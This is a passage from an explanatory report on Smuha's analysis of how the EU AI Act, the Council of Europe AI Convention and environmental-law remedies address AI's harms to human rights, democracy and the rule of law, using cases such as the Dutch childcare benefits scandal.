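Article 77, as adopted in 2024, is more promising because it lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough to tell whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act nationally, to arrange a test of the system. These powers would address the problem the Hague judges faced when they could not inspect SyRI. But the rights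 bodies cannot order a system off the market themselves. Oxford Law Blogs therefore describes rights supervision under the Act as working through administrative intermediaries, without direct enforcement.

Supporters see the Act as an advance. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, writes that the Act makes fundamental rights central to its risk-based framework. Hogan and Lasek-Markey (2024), in *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe*, think it can be a foundation for rights-based governance if the authorities enforce it.

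Critics doubt that human rights will be a secure basis for the AI Act, because the Act borrows its method from product safety law. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call it a medley of product safety and fundamental rights that may deliver too little of both. A safety standard can set a limit for lead in toys, and a laboratory can measure it, but whether an intrusion into private life is justified depends on its purpose, the alternatives and the person affected. A provider that calls a two per cent rate of false fraud alerts "acceptable" has not shown that the treatment of any wrongly flagged person was justified.

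Smuha and Yeung point out that most providers of Annex III systems can certify their own compliance. If they follow official technical standards, the law presumes that they comply. Private standards bodies write these standards, mostly with engineers with little training in human rights. They hold copyright in the standards and charge for access. Regulators step in mainly afterwards, when they have reason to suspect a problem.

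The chapter cites a study by Larson and Jordan as evidence against self-certification. They found that toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify themselves, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. This is only suggestive, since recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for unsafe toys. The chapter's other example, the French PIP breast implants, is a closer parallel. A reputable German certifier approved the implants although the manufacturer had filled them with industrial silicone. The certifier had to audit the company's quality management but did not have to inspect the implants. Outside auditors may likewise miss rights violations if they check only a company's documents about its AI.

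Much of the Act does not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, also lists two new bans. The main dates for rights are now:

| Provisions | Date of application |
|---|---|
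| The original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for Annex III systems, including the Article 27 assessment | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so these systems may escape the high-risk rules for longer. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause, and the new bans support that reading. But *One year of the AI Act*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, had already described the prospect of a delay as part of a wider rollback of rights. The critics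 have the better argument when it comes to welfare claimants, because anyone who challenges a system like SyRI in December 2026 has to rely mainly on Article 8 and data protection law, as the claimants did in 2018.

### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

Smuha had a more direct role in preparing the Council of Europe's treaty. The Council's *Liste des décisions et rapport abrégé* (2021), the minutes of a February 2021 meeting, names her as the independent scientific expert who presented most of the feasibility study to the delegations. This shows that she contributed to the preparations, but not that her paper led to the treaty. Some delegations wanted a traditional binding convention, arguing in part that the many non-binding instruments on AI worked less well in practice. Others disagreed about whether to set absolute "red lines" for some uses of AI.

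The result was the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first binding international treaty on the subject and notes that countries outside Europe can join. States that ratify it must ensure that AI activities within its scope respect human rights, from a system's design to its decommissioning. They must also prevent people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers, judicial independence or access to justice. The Convention requires remedies for violations and enough information for affected people to contest decisions. As written, it covers all four of Smuha's conditions.

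The duties are strictest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. States must also address risks from other private companies, but can choose between applying the Convention's main obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has chosen the second option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to its negotiation at the Council of Europe. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, a blog post by an auditing company, reports that 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, also took part in the negotiations. The flexibility may help countries with different laws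 to join, but it leaves a job applicant's protection against a company largely dependent on their own government.

The Convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international human rights law. A person under AI surveillance by a European security service can therefore still invoke Article 8, but not the Convention's more specific rules on AI. The AI Act similarly excludes military systems and leaves national security to the member states. Access Now argues in *UN Global Digital Compact* that the exceptions in both laws "make a mockery of any claims of promoting rights-based governance". This criticism is fair for security services, which have some of the most intrusive powers over individuals, but too sweeping for uses such as welfare and recruitment, which both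 laws can reach.

The Council of Europe developed HUDERIA, a four-part method to help states carry out the risk assessments that the Convention requires. Assessors first use a tool called COBRA to examine the system's context and decide whether the system needs closer study. They consult the people it may affect, then estimate how serious, widespread, reversible and likely the harms are. Finally, they plan how to prevent or repair those harms, and they revisit the assessment as the system changes. For SyRI, assessors would have consulted residents of the targeted neighbourhoods before the government ran their data through the model.

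HUDERIA fits Smuha's first two conditions because it translates general rights into questions that a project team can answer and gives lawyers and developers a reason to work together. RegHorizon's *The Council of Europe Expert Group*, written by a participant in the expert discussions, lists simpler tools and a vocabulary shared across sectors among the priorities for putting HUDERIA into practice. But the method is not legally binding, as the Council of Europe's *Former committees* page states, so a government can ignore its questions or answer them badly without breaking the law.

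The Convention's own enforcement is also weak. Each state must have independent bodies to oversee compliance and must report to a Conference of the Parties, where the member governments discuss how the treaty is working. Individuals cannot complain to the Conference, and the treaty has no court. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had called for a binding instrument with mechanisms to ensure its implementation, but it still warmly welcomed the draft. Its support is reasonable if the alternative was another voluntary code, but Smuha's third condition is stronger enforcement, and the Convention leaves most enforcement to each state.

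The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts only towards the total of five. In the summer of 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date for the Convention's entry into force for the EU. Until a treaty enters into force, governments that have signed or ratified it must avoid defeating its purpose, but they do not yet have to carry out its obligations.

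## Why individual rights do not fully protect democracy and the rule of law

The last of the four conditions in Smuha's human rights paper concerns the infrastructure that rights depend on, such as democracy and the rule of law. She worked out how AI could damage that infrastructure, and which laws could prevent the damage, in a September 2021 article and a 2024 book.

### Three kinds of harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Her main example is a face recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If the police stop a Black man because the software misidentified him as a suspect, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to all affected people of colour. Societal harm is a setback to an interest of society at large. Everyone, including white people whom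 the cameras never scan, has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally whatever their skin colour.

Smuha maintains that an interest everyone shares is more than the sum of individual interests, although a sceptic could disagree. She cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who saw society as an entity of its own kind, but her argument does not depend on his view, as another of her examples, political manipulation, shows. Suppose a campaign uses personal data to mislead 50,000 voters in a close election. Each of them has lost little, perhaps one badly informed vote. The most serious harm, which the sum of those losses leaves out, is that millions of other people now live under a government that may not have won fairly.

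Societal harm also tends to build up gradually and appear late. Years of misleading adverts might damage a democracy, even though a single advert does not. Responsibility is even harder to assign than when one system causes the harm, because many organisations may contribute by using similar systems.

### Three obstacles to individual lawsuits

EU law relies mainly on people who have suffered harm to go to court. Smuha gives three reasons why they often won't, all illustrated by the misled voters. A voter may not realise that software chose the advert for her, or may be unable to prove that it changed her vote (the "knowledge gap problem"). If she does find out, a lawsuit would cost far more than she lost (the "threshold problem"). She may also have agreed to the use of her data in return for a free app (the "egocentrism problem").

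The last name is a little harsh, since Smuha notes that privacy notices are often unreadable. But the problem would remain even if everyone read them carefully. As the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen points out, a company can use one person's data to target another who never shared any. The first person's consent then does not protect the second.

EU data protection law helps a little. It lets people authorise certain organisations to complain on their behalf, and member states may allow those organisations to act on their own initiative. Even then, an organisation must show that someone's data rights were infringed.

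### Remedies from environmental law

Environmental law faced a similar problem earlier. A factory's smoke may not bother the people next door, but it can harm people in other countries and future generations. EU environmental law therefore does not depend on injured individuals being willing to sue. Smuha proposes adapting three of its mechanisms to AI.

The first is public oversight, including impact assessments. Before authorities approve a project likely to affect the environment significantly, someone must assess its effects and the public can comment. Under Smuha's proposal, a welfare agency wanting to automate decisions would first assess the consequences for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would publish the assessment and invite comments before designing or buying the system. Independent auditors could check the system once it was in use.

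The second is independent monitoring. The European Environment Agency collects and publishes information on the state of the environment. A similar body for AI could track the combined effect of automated decisions across many public services, which an assessment of a single system would miss.

The third is a set of rights that people can use without proving personal harm. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, anyone can request environmental information from a public authority without giving a reason. The public can also comment on decisions and challenge unlawful ones in court. Smuha wants similar rights for AI in the public sector, including systems bought from private companies. She also suggests exploring them for private platforms that have become part of the public sphere. A civil rights group could then sue an agency for skipping the impact assessment, without first finding a claimant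 the software had harmed.

Allowing court challenges without proof of personal harm would largely remove the threshold and egocentrism problems. It would do little about the knowledge gap unless the rights to information also worked, because a group cannot challenge a system it does not know about.

### What changed in the final AI Act

Smuha applied these ideas to the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. She welcomed the plan for public supervision but objected that it relied entirely on national authorities and gave society no role. The final Act addresses some of her criticisms.

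The proposal gave neither citizens nor organisations a right to complain to the national authority. Article 85 of the final Act gives this right to "any natural or legal person" with grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). A complainant need not have suffered any harm. The amendments of July 2026 kept the right, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. But the authority only has to take complaints into account in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 does not guarantee an investigation, and it creates no new route to court.

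The Act changed less on public participation. The European Parliament had wanted to include it, as Smuha and Yeung report, but the final text does not require an authority to consult the public before adopting a system. Organisations could involve affected groups in the fundamental rights impact assessment, according to a recital, which explains the law but is not binding. Public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, where people can read it, but this gives them no say. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of her book, Smuha (2024) suggests building public input into these assessments, since the Act is now final.

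The proposed ban on manipulation required "physical or psychological harm", which Smuha criticised for leaving out societal harm. The final wording on harm is broader and covers significant harm to a person or a group, which includes collective harm but not harm to society as such. Smuha and Yeung note that the Act defines risk in terms of health, safety and fundamental rights. They dismiss the references to democracy and the rule of law that Parliament added as "little more than rhetorical flourishes".

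This criticism is slightly unfair, because the Act classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, and its rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models cover harm to "society as a whole". But it holds for public administration, since the Act does not require a welfare agency to assess how automation affects the rule of law. Smuha also warns that the Act may prevent member states from adopting stronger protections.

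*Collective Societal Risks*, a 2026 analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), identifies a similar gap in how EU law handles lawful systems that recommend, rank and nudge. EU law mostly responds to illegality or individual harm, but a shopping platform might gradually change what millions of people buy without breaking a rule or clearly harming any one of them. The agency's interest is in competition and trade, so its support for Smuha's diagnosis does not depend on her commitment to human rights.

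It disagrees with her about the remedy, however. The Board asks for better supervision, risk assessment and access to data under existing laws, including the Digital Services Act for online platforms, rather than for new legislation. This is reasonable for the largest platforms, which the Act already requires to assess risks to elections and public debate. But it offers little to someone dealing with a welfare agency, which the Act does not cover.

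### Rule of law and rule by law

In *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, the central chapter of her book *Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2024) examines what happens when public authorities use algorithms to make or inform decisions about people and companies. The software need not be sophisticated. About 158 Dutch municipalities looked for welfare fraud with what was essentially an elaborate Excel sheet, which treated working as a taxi driver or hairdresser as a sign of possible fraud. Some were still using it in 2022, two years after the ministry had urged them to stop.

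Under the rule of law, the law restrains those in power. Under rule by law, a government uses laws as instruments, without regard for their protective purpose. In *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Officials may apply rules carelessly and rigidly, or a government may deliberately use law to escape limits on its power. Her examples of deliberate use include Hungary's plan to monitor Pride gatherings with face recognition.

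Smuha names five "pathologies" through which algorithms can push a state towards rule by law:

1. The primacy of techno-rationality means that authorities put efficiency before justice. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility, targets for speed encouraged call-centre workers to close cases early. Applicants who had to reapply then waited another 30 or 60 days.
2. The supremacy of coders means that developers settle the meaning of legal terms when they turn them into software. Belgian law lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances". An official can recognise circumstances that nobody foresaw, but a programmer would have to define them in advance.
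3. The automation of legalism means that software applies rules rigidly and leaves officials little room to correct the result. Indiana's system treated even a missed phone call as a refusal to cooperate, and denied benefits on that basis.
4. The deficit of accountability means that courts, parliaments and citizens struggle to check decisions they cannot see into. Poland uses an algorithm to flag companies for possible tax fraud, which can lead the authorities to freeze a company's bank account. Disclosing how the algorithm works can bring up to five years in prison.
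5. Systemic vulnerability means that whoever controls the software can change how the state treats everyone at once. After Donald Trump ordered stricter immigration detention, the US immigration agency altered its risk assessment tool so that it could no longer recommend release.

The American case fits the fifth pathology better than the second, because the coders carried out a political decision. Smuha partly concedes this by adding that the power may really belong to whoever pays the coders. A minister who can blame "the system" may be more dangerous than a programmer with too much influence.

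Smuha chose cases that show a risk to the rule of law, so they show that the damage can happen but not how often. She acknowledges this and says algorithms make existing problems worse rather than cause them. Research she cites on police software suggests that the workplace affects how officers use it. Officers in Berlin felt pressure to follow predictions about burglaries, partly because nobody would blame them for doing so, whereas officers in the Netherlands worked with their system more collaboratively. The researchers attributed the difference to social norms rather than to the technology.

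### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Smuha's main example of the careless route to rule by law is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013 the public learned that a criminal scheme had defrauded the Dutch state of benefits for years, and the tax authority became much stricter. It paid childcare benefit in advance after minimal checks and verified the details later. Under the law, a parent whose benefit was revised owed "the entire amount of the recovery". The authority took an all-or-nothing approach, so a parent who could not prove some of the childcare hours or her own contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if she had acted in good faith. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of her own costs might owe the full €10,000.

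According to the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, 15 per cent of the parents received repayment demands. An early official estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many families fell into serious financial hardship, and the authorities took some children from their parents. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each.

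The tax authority also used software trained on past correct and incorrect applications to identify new ones that might be fraudulent. It used citizenship as one of its indicators and selected applicants of foreign origin for closer scrutiny. The software helped the authority investigate on a larger scale and made the discrimination harder to detect.

The case is better evidence for some of the five pathologies than for others. It is strong evidence of a deficit of accountability, since parents could not see why the authority had singled them out, but weak evidence for the supremacy of coders, because tax officials chose the harsh reading of the law. Judges accepted that reading for years without asking whether the demands were proportionate, until the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, changed its position in 2019. Smuha acknowledges that officials can be just as rigid without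 software, but argues that the software increased the scale of the injustice.

The scandal does not fit her account of the obstacles to lawsuits well either. The parents' losses were enormous, so the threshold problem hardly applied, and they had not consented to discrimination. They had legal remedies, but the courts failed to protect them. This failure supports the fourth condition more directly than it supports the theory of societal harm. Even a parent who won would usually have overturned only her own repayment demand. Smuha therefore wants judges to be able to review a whole system and the choices behind its design.

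Many Dutch scholars responded to the scandal by calling for a more individual and humane approach to the law. Ranchordás (2024) focuses instead on constitutional rights and the administrative procedures that put them into practice. Smuha wants officials to have enough discretion to correct unjust results, but discretion helps only if they want to do so. A tax official convinced that parents were cheating might have used that discretion against them. A procedure that parents can enforce, such as a right to see the evidence and have someone independent assess proportionality, would protect them better.

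### Whether human rights law can reach societal harm

Courts have sometimes used individual rights to deal with problems that affect a whole society. Smuha mentions *Urgenda*, in which an environmental foundation sued the Dutch state over climate change. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Smuha accepts that the case shows what human rights can do, but says that claimants typically still have to show individual harm.

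A later case weakens her reservation. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights let an association of older women challenge Swiss climate policy without proving that its members were individually victims. The association succeeded even though the Court rejected the claims of four individual women, who did not meet its strict test for victims. But the judges stressed the special features of climate change, so a group challenging a welfare algorithm cannot assume the same treatment.

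Climate change also threatens people's lives and homes, which the Convention clearly protects. Damage to the rule of law can be harder to connect to a particular right, but it can be done. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), a lawn turf company complained about a constitutional court panel that included an improperly elected judge. The European Court found a violation of the right to a fair trial, so a commercial dispute led to a ruling on the independence of the country's highest judges. Later that year, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected the European Court's authority to assess how the Tribunal's judges had been chosen. The European Court could identify the damage to the rule of law, but repairing it depended on Poland accepting the judgment.

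### Measuring damage to the rule of law

Smuha recognises that the environmental analogy is weakest on measurement. A regulator can measure the pollution in a river and set a limit, but the rule of law has no comparable unit. She suggests breaking it into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index and the European Commission's annual reports do.

Such indices are probably too coarse for this purpose. The Rule of Law Index ranked the Netherlands fifth out of 128 countries in 2020, the year a parliamentary committee called the treatment of the childcare parents an "unprecedented injustice". Narrower indicators would be more useful, such as how often people get an agency's automated decisions overturned on appeal and how long they wait for a correction. But an agency could game those indicators too, as Indiana's call centres did when they closed cases early to look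 faster.

Environmental law also has failings. In 2017, the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention found that the EU did not fully comply with its duties on access to justice. Some scholars think environmental law focuses too much on society and should recognise an individual right to a healthy environment. People who disagree about politics can usually agree that a river is poisoned, but they may not agree on whether a targeted advert is manipulation or ordinary campaigning.

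Smuha uses the analogy to show that law can protect an interest without requiring an injured individual, and it works well for that limited purpose. She doesn't claim that it always holds. She adds that different societal interests may need different remedies, and that rules covering only AI could miss the same harm from other technologies. The EU's limited powers are another constraint, since the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's authority over the internal market. Environmental law is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the EU's first environmental measures relied on the same authority until the member states added a specific environmental power to the treaties.
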